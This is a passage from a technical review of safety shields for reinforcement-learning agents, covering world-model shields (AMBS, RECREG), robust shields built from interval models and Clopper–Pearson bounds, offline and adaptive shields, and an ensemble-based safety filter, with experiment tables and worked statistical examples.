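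Each agent had only one run per game, so chance may account for some of the differences. The huge gain in Seaquest calls for particular caution because in the earlier version of the work, which used the older DreamerV2 and a slightly different safety rule, the shield cut violations in that game from 15,697 to 4,889 but lowered the best score from 11,400 to 7,040. The reductions of more than 90% in KungFuMaster and DoubleDunk are much less likely to be due to chance.

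### When the policy fights the shield

In the Atari games, the actions that earn reward are mostly safe, but in Safety Gym, a set of robot navigation tasks, the fastest route to the goal often leads through a hazard. When Goodall and Belardinelli applied AMBS there unchanged, the agent's results varied widely. They think the two policies worked against each other, with the task policy driving towards the hazard, the backup policy braking, and the task policy then trying the same route again. The task policy has no incentive to learn a detour, because it trains in simulated rollouts that reward the short cut and don't include the shield.

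Their solution was to give the task policy some information about safety. The simplest version subtracts the predicted cost of violations from the reward during training. The table compares this version of AMBS with a DreamerV3 agent that has an adjustable penalty but no shield. Both agents steer by camera images. The numbers are averages over five runs.

| Task | Frames | Violations, AMBS | Violations, penalty only | Return, AMBS | Return, penalty only |
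|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

AMBS had 43% to 63% fewer violations but learned its task more slowly. This is better evidence than the Atari results because there are five runs per method and the competing method is also designed to be safe. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shield, since the two methods also set their penalties differently.

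The simple penalty became unstable when Goodall and Belardinelli extended training on PointGoal1 to 10 million frames, but two other, more elaborate versions remained stable. One of them scales down the reward in simulated futures that contain a violation, so that the policy no longer learns from high-reward but dangerous routes.

### Checking whether the backup policy can still save the agent

RECREG, which Goodall and Belardinelli published in October 2026, changes what the shield checks with the world model. It simulates the proposed action once and then lets the backup policy act for the rest of the forecast. If the backup policy can keep the agent safe, the shield allows the proposed action. The robot 20 tiles from the ledge could then speed up, provided its backup policy had learned to brake.

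The experiments used DreamerV3 on Seaquest, with five runs per method and two separate safety rules. The first rule resembled the one in the AMBS experiment. The second required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, so the agent had to remember when it had picked one up. With both rules, RECREG earned more reward than AMBS and the penalty method while keeping the violation rate low. The first rule was a weak test of safety because it largely describes good play, and even the unprotected agent rarely broke it.

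RECREG also limits the risk of a whole episode, which AMBS does not. The simplest way is to divide the permitted risk equally among the steps. A limit of 5% over 100 steps leaves 0.05% per step, and the model must be accurate enough to detect a risk this small. With a 30-step horizon, the sharper bound then requires about 10 billion visits to each pair of state and action, more than any experiment could provide. Yet in small grid worlds and games, where RECREG ran without a neural world model, it reached the required safety in almost all cases by the end of training. The exceptions were mostly in the larger environments. This is further evidence that the bounds greatly overstate the data such shields need in practice.

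Simulating futures also becomes less useful when the permitted risk is small. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1 in 100,000, a shield would have to simulate about 300,000 futures without a violation for every decision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* instead calculates how the uncertainty spreads. The shield uses the predicted average and spread of the state at each step to compute those at the next. It then checks that nearly all of the predicted range stays safe and ends up where the backup policy is known to work. The computing time grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, whatever the permitted risk. But the calculation approximates every forecast by a bell curve, which may miss unlikely outcomes, and Gaussian processes work poorly with data as complex as images.

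Other recent shields differ in how much they rely on the forecast. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interrupts the agent if its action would prove unsafe within the next N steps, then simulates the alternatives to find the safe action with the highest reward. Its model can be a simulator or learned during training. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a dynamics model only to obtain a better internal state. Several critics, rather than a forecast, then check whether an action's expected future cost fits within the remaining safety budget.

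## Shields built from counted transitions

An agent that estimates transition probabilities by counting can be badly wrong when the counts are small. If an action has a 5% chance of sending a robot over a ledge, the robot has a 36% chance of never falling in 20 trials. The observed frequency is then zero, and a shield computed from it would rate the action as perfectly safe.

The agent's own choices make such errors worse. If 100 actions each carry a 5% risk, about 36 of them will show no harm after 20 trials each. The shield allows these actions, and the agent can choose whichever earns the most. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) warns that statistical errors in estimated probabilities can lead to undesirable outcomes, and instead uses an interval model, which gives each transition a range of probabilities.

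In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute a shield from an interval model. They sample every action in every state a fixed number of times and put an interval around each transition probability. For each state, they then calculate the lowest risk of a violation that the agent can achieve under the worst-case probabilities within those intervals. The shield permits only behaviour whose worst-case risk stays within the limit.

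Suppose a drone next to a building has tried to fly north 100 times. It reached the cell to the north 93 times, the wind blew it into a narrow passage 5 times, and it hit the building twice. If it then flies as safely as possible, its risk of a later collision is 1% from the northern cell and 20% from the passage. The observed frequencies give "north" a total collision risk of 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.93 × 0.01, or 3.9%.

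With a separate 95% interval for each result, the chance of hitting the building could be as high as 7.0%, and the chance of reaching the northern cell as low as 86.1%. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so the passage gets the remaining 6.9%. The worst-case risk is therefore 9.3%. If the risk limit is 5%, a shield based on frequencies permits "north", but a robust shield forbids it.

The limit applies to the whole run, however long it is. The agent carries its remaining risk allowance from state to state, as in the earlier shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which needed known probabilities. An agent with a 10% allowance that takes an action with a 10% chance of disaster must avoid all risk afterwards. On the interval model, the robust shield permits every policy that is safe in the worst case and no others, if its risk calculation is exact.

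### Sharing 5% among 40,000 intervals

Robust shielding uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, introduced in 1934. Suppose k out of n trials led to a certain next state, and the interval may miss the true transition probability with a chance of at most τ. The upper end is the transition probability at which the chance of k or fewer such results in n trials is τ/2. The lower end is the transition probability at which the chance of k or more is τ/2.

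Statisticians call this method exact because its confidence never falls below the stated level, even with very few trials. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) points out that the name is slightly misleading because the true confidence is often higher.

If a transition has never occurred in n trials, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is

1 − (τ/2)^(1/n)

An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 pairs of state and action. Each pair could lead to any of the 100 states, so there are 40,000 possible transitions. If each interval had a confidence of 95%, up to 2,000 of them could be expected to miss the true probability, and a single miss next to a hazard could make the shield unsafe. To be 95% confident that all the intervals are right, the designers can divide the permitted error of 5% equally among them. The chance that at least one interval is wrong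 is at most the sum of their individual chances, so each may have an error of

τ = 0.05 / 40,000 = 0.00000125

The upper bound on the probability of an unseen transition falls below 1% when 1 − 0.000000625^(1/n) < 0.01. This requires 1,422 samples of that state and action, or about 569,000 for all 400 state-action pairs. The table compares this with other ways of reaching 1%.

| Intervals | Samples per state and action | Samples for all 400 pairs |
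|---|---|---|
| one Clopper–Pearson interval at 95% | 368 | |
| 40,000 Clopper–Pearson intervals, 95% overall | 1,422 | 569,000 |
| 1,600 Clopper–Pearson intervals, 95% overall | 1,102 | 441,000 |
| 40,000 Hoeffding intervals, 95% overall | 71,400 | 28.6 million |

Dividing the error among 40,000 intervals multiplies the data needed by less than four, because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/τ. The type of interval matters far more for rare events. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of the same width whatever the observed frequency, whereas a Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower when the frequency is close to 0 or 1. The difference is much smaller for frequencies near one half. Meggendorfer and colleagues combined better intervals with knowledge of the model's structure and reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

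For the drone next to the building, the stricter confidence raises the worst-case risk of "north" after 100 trials from 9.3% to about 20%. With 10,000 trials in the same proportions, the risk falls to about 4.8%, and the shield permits the action.

The guarantee also requires fixing the number of samples in advance. If the intervals are too wide for a shield, collecting more data and trying again is unsound when each attempt uses the full permitted error, because it amounts to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show this in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* and found the mistake in most earlier work of this kind.

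Planning for three attempts, each using a third of the permitted error, raises the number of samples needed only slightly, from 1,422 to 1,531. For an open-ended number of attempts, Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid together however long sampling continues. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

### Ruling out what has never happened

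Limiting each unseen transition to 1% still leaves a large risk over a long run. If every action might lead to an unsafe state 1% of the time, the worst-case risk is 63% over 100 steps, and a violation is certain in a run without end. More samples reduce the 1% but never bring it to zero. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to a coin that has so far always landed on tails. Heads will eventually come up if its probability is above zero, but no finite number of tails can show whether the probability is zero.

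Robust shielding therefore needs one of two assumptions. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) used both in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* to make guarantees for unlimited runs practical. Earlier methods could need more computing time than the age of the universe for a system with a few states, while theirs often gave a reasonably precise answer within minutes.

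An engineer can list which transitions are possible without giving their probabilities. A drone on a grid, for example, might reach only four cells from any cell. That leaves 1,600 transitions instead of 40,000, but sharing the permitted error among fewer intervals saves only 22% of the samples, as the table shows. The main benefit is that every transition missing from the list is known to have zero probability without any sampling. An action with only one possible result needs no samples either.

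The alternative is to assume a minimum probability, p_min, for every possible transition. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues add up the lower ends of the intervals for all the next states seen so far. If p_min is 5% and the sum exceeds 95%, the remaining probability is too small for another transition, so every possible next state has been seen.

With the confidence level from the example, an action that always has the same result passes this test after 279 samples. An action with four equally likely results needs about 28,000, because the uncertainty in the lower ends of all four intervals adds up. The same intervals allow a second test, which checks each unseen transition separately and rules it out if the upper end of its interval is below p_min. This test takes 279 samples however many results the action has.

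Both tests fail if a possible transition is less likely than p_min. If p_min is 5%, the shield may classify a gust that blows the drone into a wall once in 1,000 flights as impossible. A smaller p_min is safer but takes more data. At 0.1%, even the test that needs fewer samples requires about 14,300 per state and action.

### From no shield to nearly full reward

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues tested their shield on two variants each of three simulated environments:

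- In media streaming, the agent chooses between fast and slow delivery to keep a data buffer from running empty. It must not use the fast option more than 50 times or, in the other variant, let a separate danger level rise above 20.
- In the bomb grid, a robot on a 15 × 15 grid has to reach coloured areas without touching a bomb. In the other variant, it may touch a bomb if it then reaches a medical station within ten steps and stays there for another step.
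- In Pacman, the agent collects coins while avoiding a ghost. In the slippery variant, one move in ten goes in the wrong direction.

The required probability of staying safe was 95% in Pacman, 99% in the second bomb grid and 50% in the other four variants.

In Pacman, the coins alone can form up to 2²⁸ combinations, but the shield's model leaves them out because they don't affect whether the ghost catches Pacman. The model has 4,624 states, each made up of the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost.

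The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action, with an overall confidence of 95%, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The bomb grid has 225 states and 5 actions, so 20,000 samples of each pair would come to 22.5 million. They compared four shields: one computed from the true probabilities, one from the observed frequencies, and two robust ones. They gave one robust shield a list of the possible transitions and the other only p_min.

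With too few samples, the intervals could be so wide that no policy met the safety requirement in the worst case, so no robust shield could be built, as in slippery Pacman. The version without the list also needed enough data to work out which transitions exist. Once a robust shield was available, the agent met the requirement in the tests, but at first it was much safer than necessary and earned less reward. More samples narrowed the intervals, and the reward approached that of the agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

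By contrast, the shield computed from observed frequencies often earned a high reward even with little data, but it frequently missed the required level of safety with small and moderate samples. Both kinds of shield used the same number of samples, so the difference comes from how they treat uncertainty.

The tests are too small to confirm the strictest requirement, the 1% risk limit in the second bomb grid. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, or 45 across the three seeds. Even if all 45 were safe, this would show with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 6%, so the case for the robust shield in that task rests mainly on the proof.

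### What model error costs in reward

The safety guarantee holds at any sample size for which a shield exists, as long as the intervals contain the true probabilities. Model error reduces the reward because the shield forbids some policies that are actually safe.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let η be the largest total variation distance between any action's true transition probabilities and any probabilities its intervals allow. Over T steps, the best policy that is safe in the real environment has a worst-case risk in the interval model that can exceed its real risk by at most T × η. This gap can grow with each step, as errors do in a world model's forecast.

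To bring the risk back under the limit, the agent can sometimes follow a more cautious policy instead. Suppose that policy's worst-case risk is below the limit by a margin κ. If the agent chooses it at the start of a run with probability

T × η / (κ + T × η)

the average risk is within the limit again. This is the term in the bound that combines model error and horizon. With T = 100, κ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the agent has to be cautious in half of its runs. With η = 0.0001, it is cautious in 9% of them.

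A smaller T reduces this term, but the proof assumes that the agent also switches to the cautious policy after T steps and may lose all the reward it would have earned later. With a discount factor of 0.99, η = 0.0001 and κ = 0.1, the best compromise is a T of about 280 steps. The bound then allows a loss of 28% of the range between the lowest and highest possible returns, even without its other error terms.

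In the example with 100 states and no list of possible transitions, the bound requires about 143,000 samples of each state and action for an error of 0.0001, even if every action always has the same result. The experiments came close to the reward of the known model with at most 20,000. The bound therefore greatly overstates the data needed in practice, and is useful mainly as a proof that the loss disappears as the data grow.

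### The samples include the dangerous actions

The main limitation of robust shielding is how it gets its data. Meggendorfer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access to an unknown environment. The most convenient is a simulator that can be set to any state, so every action can be tried there as often as necessary. A more restricted kind allows only runs from a starting state, and the most restricted is a fixed set of recorded data.

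The robust shielding experiments used the most convenient kind of sampling, in which a simulator makes every move the same number of times. This includes placing the robot next to a bomb and moving it onto the bomb. Nothing protects the robot during sampling, because the shield is built only after all the samples are in. On a physical machine, this procedure would cause the accidents the shield is supposed to prevent.

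Sampling would be slower as well as dangerous if each run began from a starting state, because the robot would have to travel to each state before trying an action there. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead counts transitions while the agent learns.

Collecting the samples in a simulator harms nobody, but the 95% confidence then covers only sampling error in the simulator. If the real floor where the agent works is more slippery than the simulated one, the true probabilities may lie outside the intervals. More simulated samples make this more likely because they narrow the intervals around the simulator's probabilities.

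### A shield from a fixed record

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build an interval model from a log of past behaviour, given lists of the unsafe states and possible transitions. They use Hoeffding intervals with an overall confidence of 90%. The shield forbids an action if the agent's worst-case chance of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe state would be too low, even with the safest behaviour afterwards.

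This shield, like the probabilistic shields that Könighofer and colleagues describe, doesn't track the risks the agent has already taken, so its guarantee is weaker than that of robust shielding. In three of their four test environments, the limit was 20% per action.

The shield restricts algorithms that try to improve on the policy that produced the log. One of these, SPIBB, copies the old policy wherever the log contains too few examples of an action, with a cutoff of three or seven depending on the environment. Galesloot and colleagues also apply the shield to the old policy, so that SPIBB doesn't copy dangerous actions from it.

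They tested this on randomly generated environments with 50 states, a boat near a waterfall (26 states), a frozen lake with holes (64 states) and a version of Pacman with two ghosts (about 118,000 states). They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average return and the average of the ten worst runs.

The shield helped most when the log was small, and it generally improved the worst runs more than the average. In Pacman, at every log size, the ten worst shielded runs had a better average return than all the unshielded runs. With little data on the frozen lake, the shielded agent avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With large logs, the shielded and unshielded algorithms performed about equally well in most cases.

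These gains with small logs probably don't come from the guarantee. On the frozen lake, an action has at most three possible results, so there are at most 768 transitions. At the required confidence, a Hoeffding interval extends about 1.1 on either side of the estimate after four samples of a state and action, so it excludes no probability. Narrowing it to 0.1 takes about 480 samples. With less data, there may be no action that meets the limit. The shield then permits the least risky action and any others almost as good, and the theorem no longer applies. At this stage, the agent may benefit mostly from the list of possible transitions, which shows where it could fall into a hole.

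In some environments, however, more data lowered the reward earned by the shielded version of the old policy. As the intervals narrowed, more actions met the fixed limit, including some that were fairly risky. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen limits that worked well for small logs and used them for logs of every size.

In three of the environments, the logs came from an even mixture of a sensible policy and random actions, and in the waterfall task the policy was 95% random. Such logs contain many dangerous actions from which to estimate the risks. A careful operator's log would contain few actions that look dangerous, so the intervals for those actions would stay wide and the shield would tend to forbid them, including the ones that are safe.

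## Shields rebuilt while the agent is learning

An agent can count transitions while it learns its task, so the same experience improves both its policy and its shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that keep the risk low instead of ruling it out, and used formal verification to compute the risks from a model. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) describes a loop that starts without a model. The agent explores, a learning algorithm turns its recorded experience into a simplified model of what matters for safety, and the model yields a shield for the next round.

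*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues published in August 2026, simplifies the learning problem by supplying a list of the possible transitions, so only their probabilities are unknown. The agent starts with a very imprecise shield and replaces it as the transition counts grow. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also use an interval model, but they finish sampling before they compute a shield.

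### The shield's rule and its fallback

Brorholt and colleagues want a safe final policy, a high reward and few violations during training. The last aim conflicts with the other two, because an agent that takes fewer risks learns less about where the risks are. They also assume no access to a simulator that can start from any state.

By default, the method re-estimates the transition probabilities from all the transitions so far every 1,000 episodes and computes a new shield. Between these updates, the agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state. The agent usually takes the best action that the shield permits, but in 5% of steps it ignores the shield and picks an action at random. Every step, random or not, adds one to a count.

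The default is a robust shield, which computes each action's risk over the next 100 steps under the worst probabilities the intervals allow. It permits every action with a risk of at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky action and any others within one percentage point of it, the same rule Galesloot and colleagues use for recorded data. For example, if three actions have risks of 30%, 30.6% and 45%, the shield permits the first two.

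The first shield has no data behind it, so almost every action looks too dangerous and the shield mostly uses the fallback, which may not block much. Suppose a gust might push a drone towards a wall whatever the drone does, and each uncertain transition could have any probability from 0.0001 to 0.9999, the starting range in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. The worst-case risk of a crash is 99.99% one step from the wall and still about 99.9% ten steps away. These risks differ by less than one percentage point, so the fallback permits an action that leads towards the wall as well as one that leads away from it.

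The list of transitions can help from the start if it shows that an action cannot lead to a violation. But if every route could lead to a violation, the shield needs transition counts to determine which routes are safer.

### Intervals that shrink faster than the errors

The default intervals come from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, which calls them linearly updating intervals. They treat the starting range as if it rested on a few imaginary trials. If an action led to a certain state k times in N trials, and the starting range runs from l to u, the new interval runs from

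(n × l + k) / (n + N) to (n × u + k) / (n + N)

Here n is the number of imaginary trials, normally 10 in these experiments. If any observed frequency lies below its current interval, n drops to 5 for the lower ends, and if any lies above, n drops to 5 for the upper ends. The smaller n gives the new data more weight.

In the earlier example, a drone flew north 100 times and hit a building twice. The interval for the probability of hitting the building is then 1.8% to 10.9%.

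The second option is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an interval with a statistical guarantee. It extends the following distance on either side of the estimate:

√( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

δ_T is each uncertain transition's share of the overall permitted error.

The table compares the two for an action with two equally likely results. The Hoeffding column assumes 1,600 uncertain transitions and an overall error of 10%, the level used in the experiments.

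| Trials | Width, linearly updating | Chance that it contains the true probability | Width, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 points | 99.8% | whole range |
| 100 | 9.1 points | 63% | 46 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point | 22% | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 7% | 4.6 points |

Linearly updating intervals become precise with much less data, partly because they become overconfident. Their width is inversely proportional to the number of trials, while the typical error of an observed frequency shrinks only with the square root of that number. After 1,000 trials, the frequency is typically off by 1.6 percentage points, but the interval is only one point wide. An error of that size may be harmless in a single step, but a robust shield built on such intervals no longer covers a true worst case. Brorholt and colleagues claim a statistical guarantee only for the Hoeffding version.

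They also tried a single estimate for each probability with no interval at all.

Giving new data more weight can also help when the environment changes, a benefit these experiments didn't test. For example, once a robot's brakes wear out, counts from its first month may mislead the shield. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* handles such changes by capping the weight of old data. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the transition probabilities partway through learning, which reversed which action was best. Of the three methods they compared, only the one with linearly updating intervals found the best policy both before and after the swap. A lower cap made it adapt faster. Hoeffding's guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes fixed probabilities.

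### The first 1,000 episodes

Brorholt and colleagues tested adaptive shielding in five small environments:

- In aircraft (1,665 states), the agent has to keep a minimum vertical distance from a passing plane that changes altitude at random. An episode lasts 20 steps.
- In antlion (400 states), an ant has to walk around a predator to reach a goal. The closer it gets, the more likely it is to slip towards the predator.
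- In sinkholes (400 states), the agent can choose between several goals of different value, but it may slip in a random direction and fall into a hole.
- In crossroads (202 states), the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe. The other pays more, but the agent may slip into an unsafe state.
- In gravity (2,000 states), the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. Later checkpoints are riskier, and the agent can end the episode early at an exit.

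The researchers ran each configuration 100 times. One comparison agent had no shield, only a penalty for violations, and another had a shield computed from the true probabilities. After training, they used a model checker to calculate each final policy's risk exactly, so these safety figures, unlike those for robust shielding, don't depend on a small sample of test episodes.

Model accuracy, measured as the average total variation distance between the estimated and true probabilities, improved by far the most in the first 1,000 episodes. After one or two updates, the shield could usually find actions that met the 5% limit and seldom needed the fallback. The exceptions were the aircraft task, where the other plane's random movements took more data to learn, and the robust shield with Hoeffding intervals, which in some cases never became precise enough.

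One thousand episodes amount to at most 20,000 steps in the aircraft environment and about 100,000 in the crossroads environment. That is a lot for an environment with 202 states, but the agent also uses those steps to learn its task.

The accuracy curve flattens after the first update partly because the researchers averaged accuracy over all states and actions equally, including those the agent rarely visits. The estimates along the agent's usual route keep improving, but this barely changes the average. It can also be reasonable for an agent to leave some estimates poor, because it could improve them only by visiting potentially dangerous states.

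In most of the environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as the shield with the true probabilities. The cost was in reward, most clearly in gravity:

| Agent in gravity | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| adaptive shield | 8.27 | about 4% |
| shield with true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The two shielded agents were about equally safe, so most of the difference in their rewards comes from imprecise estimates and the exploration those estimates prevented.

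The default method exceeded the 5% limit in aircraft, where its final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. There, the shield mostly used its fallback, which puts no upper limit on risk. Even without the fallback, the total risk can exceed the limit, as it can with other shields that judge each action separately.

### How a cautious shield starves itself of data

Brorholt and colleagues found that an agent may not end up with a good shield, however many episodes it completes. A robust shield blocks an action if its worst-case risk is high, either because the agent has seen the action go wrong or because it has hardly tried it. In the second case, blocking the action also stops the agent from collecting data that could show the action is safe, so the interval around its estimated risk stays wide and the shield keeps blocking it.

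The agent's random actions can include ones the shield forbids because, when the researchers limited them to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. This made no difference in some environments, where the first route was good enough, but in antlion and gravity the agent missed better routes.

A 5% exploration rate supplies data slowly. In a state with four actions, the agent takes any particular blocked action in 1.25% of its visits. Suppose a blocked action is harmless, but a fall is listed as one of its possible results. With linearly updating intervals, the upper bound on the probability of a fall drops to 5% after 95 trials, or about 7,600 visits to that state. With the Hoeffding intervals from the table, this takes about 2,100 trials, or 166,000 visits. Each state also needs its own counts, because trials in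 one grid cell provide no information about the next. Filters for continuous systems can often apply data from one state to similar states nearby.

The random actions also make training less safe. If one of the four actions in a state is fatal, the agent takes it on 1.25% of its visits to that state, even with a perfect shield. Over 100 steps, the agent has a 99.4% chance of ignoring the shield at least once. The researchers accept this because they assume some violations are unavoidable when the probabilities are unknown. They suggest that future versions could favour rarely tried actions instead of choosing uniformly, which would make the same number of risky steps more informative.

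A map of the states the ant visited in one antlion run shows how much the type of estimate matters. With either kind of interval, the ant reached the goal, but only along a few narrow paths. With single estimates, it hardly ever left its starting area. Without a shield, or with one that used the true probabilities, it passed close to the predator and ranged more freely around its route.

### Why pessimism did not always make the agent safer

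An optimistic shield uses the same intervals as a robust one but assumes the most favourable probabilities in them. At the start it permits almost everything, and it blocks an action only after the data show it is dangerous. In the aircraft task, the robust shields did not lead to the safest policies, although one would expect agents with optimistic shields to be less safe.

Suppose a pilot can choose between two manoeuvres, and the limit on the risk of a near-miss is 5%. The first manoeuvre has caused 80 near-misses in 1,000 trials, and the interval for its risk is 7.9% to 8.9%. The second has caused none in 10 trials, and its interval is 0% to 33%. A robust shield uses the top of each interval. Neither manoeuvre meets the limit on that basis, so the shield falls back to the first, because 8.9% is less than 33%. An optimistic shield uses the bottom of each interval and permits only the second,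 because 0% is within the limit and 7.9% is not. If the second manoeuvre's true risk is 2%, the pilot soon gathers the data to show it under the optimistic shield, while the robust shield keeps the pilot on a manoeuvre four times as dangerous.

Brorholt and colleagues describe this pattern in the aircraft task. The agent finds an imperfect route early on and follows it often, so that route looks safer than ones the agent has barely tried. The shield then restricts the agent to that route. Since the agent returns most often to places where it earns a lot, the routes it knows best also tend to be profitable. As a result, the adaptive agent earned slightly more than the agent with the true probabilities, by taking slightly more risk.

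Optimism does more harm if the untried manoeuvre is really the worse one. If its true risk is 30%, ten trials would produce about three near-misses, which is enough evidence to block it, but the shield won't reflect them until its next update, which may be hundreds of episodes away. Until then, only the penalty for violations discourages the agent from trying it again. The researchers suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter. This would put most of the risk at the beginning, so it suits a cheap robot better than an expensive one.

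### More frequent updates were not always better

The results for the final policies don't support updating the shield as often as computing time allows. Each cell of the table gives the reward, then the share of unsafe episodes.

| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.99, 10.5% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.81, 7.8% | 14.72, 7.0% |
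| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | −10.46, 11.0% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.17, 3.7% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 84.78, 4.1% | 57.05, 3.6% | 54.40, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 2.95, 1.9% | 8.27, 3.9% | 11.02, 3.5% | 12.92, 8.2% |

In crossroads, the interval between updates made no difference. In antlion, updating every 250 or 500 episodes greatly reduced the reward and at least doubled the share of unsafe episodes compared with the default. In sinkholes, the same settings gave the highest reward. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single setting is best.

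The length of the first phase may explain much of the pattern. If the initial fallback blocks little, the agent explores fairly freely until the first update. An early update gives it a shield based on a quarter or half of the usual data, which may confine it to a poor route before it has found a good one. This explanation fits aircraft, antlion and gravity, but not sinkholes, where the goals lie far apart and the outcome depends heavily on which one the agent happens to find. The table leaves out violations during training. A longer first phase with a weak shield probably causes more violations, so updating late may improve the final policy but make early training less safe.

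Updating the shield also disrupts learning because it changes which actions the agent can take, and a policy that suited the old set may not suit the new one. In antlion, sinkholes and gravity, the reward fell after an update and then recovered as the policy adapted. The first update changed the shield most.

### Horizons from 6 to 200 steps

Brorholt and colleagues also varied the safety horizon while keeping the 5% limit. In antlion and sinkholes, the share of unsafe episodes stayed between about 3% and 5%, with no clear trend. In aircraft, the results did not change once the horizon exceeded the episode's 20 steps, and even a horizon of six gave nearly the same result. The horizon had a large effect in the other two environments.

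| Horizon | Reward, gravity | Unsafe, gravity | Reward, crossroads | Unsafe, crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 12 | 23.16 | 33.3% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 150 | 3.81 | 2.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

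In the crossroads environment, the only decision that matters comes at the start, and the roads are 100 steps long. A shield with a horizon of 75 steps was no better than no shield, because the agent always took the dangerous road. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent always took the safe road.

The sudden change is a little puzzling. If the risk were the same at every step of the dangerous road, a total of 40.1% would mean about 0.5% per step. A 12-step check with accurate probabilities would calculate a risk of almost 6% and reject the road. Most of the danger may lie near the end of the road, or the shield may approve a road only if the agent can reach its end within the horizon. In the second case, both roads would fail any shorter check, and the fallback would permit both.

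In gravity, the change was gradual, and reward fell with every gain in safety. SPICE's longest horizons sometimes caused more violations, but here the agent kept getting safer as the horizon grew to 200 steps, where it earned almost no reward.

Part of that loss comes from counting real risks further ahead. The rest comes from uncertainty, which also accumulates over the horizon. Suppose a route is actually harmless, but the intervals allow for a fall at every step. For the worst-case risk of the whole route to stay within 5%, the upper end of the interval for a fall must be below 0.85% per step over 6 steps, and below 0.051% over 100. With linearly updating intervals, reaching the 6-step limit takes about 580 trials of each action on the route, and reaching the 100-step limit takes about 9,700. Until the agent has that many, a robust shield with the longer horizon treats the harmless route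 as too dangerous, and in gravity an agent can always leave by the exit instead.

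## Filters that avoid what the learned model is unsure of

Counting transitions doesn't work for a robot with continuous positions and speeds, because the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. The uncertainty measure has to carry over to similar states. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) use a group of neural networks to estimate uncertainty in this way. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a safety filter entirely inside a learned dynamics model. The filter is a neural network that loses reward when the simulated agent fails or enters a region where the model's predictions are uncertain.

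### Seven networks and their disagreement

Dyna-SAuR learns the dynamics with an ensemble of seven networks, all trained on the same real transitions but in different random batches. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state. The networks' predictions converge where data are plentiful but can differ elsewhere.

Suppose the robot on the slippery floor has only braked at speeds up to 3. All seven networks predict that braking at speed 3 slows it by one unit. At speed 6, one network might predict a loss of 0.5 and another a loss of 1.5. This gap shows that the data don't determine how much braking slows the robot at speed 6.

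Random noise also makes predictions uncertain, but collecting more data doesn't remove it. If gusts push a drone sideways, all seven networks learn the same spread of outcomes. Dyna-SAuR therefore separates noise from disagreement between the networks and sets a threshold only for the disagreement. It treats a state and action as certain if their disagreement is below the threshold. It also stops a simulated run when the accumulated disagreement exceeds a second threshold.

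Seven networks can still all make the same wrong prediction. If the robot's sensors don't register an icy patch on the floor, all seven will predict normal braking there. Eisele and colleagues found that wherever the model was classed as certain, its actual error, averaged over 32 random actions, was below 0.01. That is reassuring, although the error for a single action could still be large.

### Which actions the filter permits

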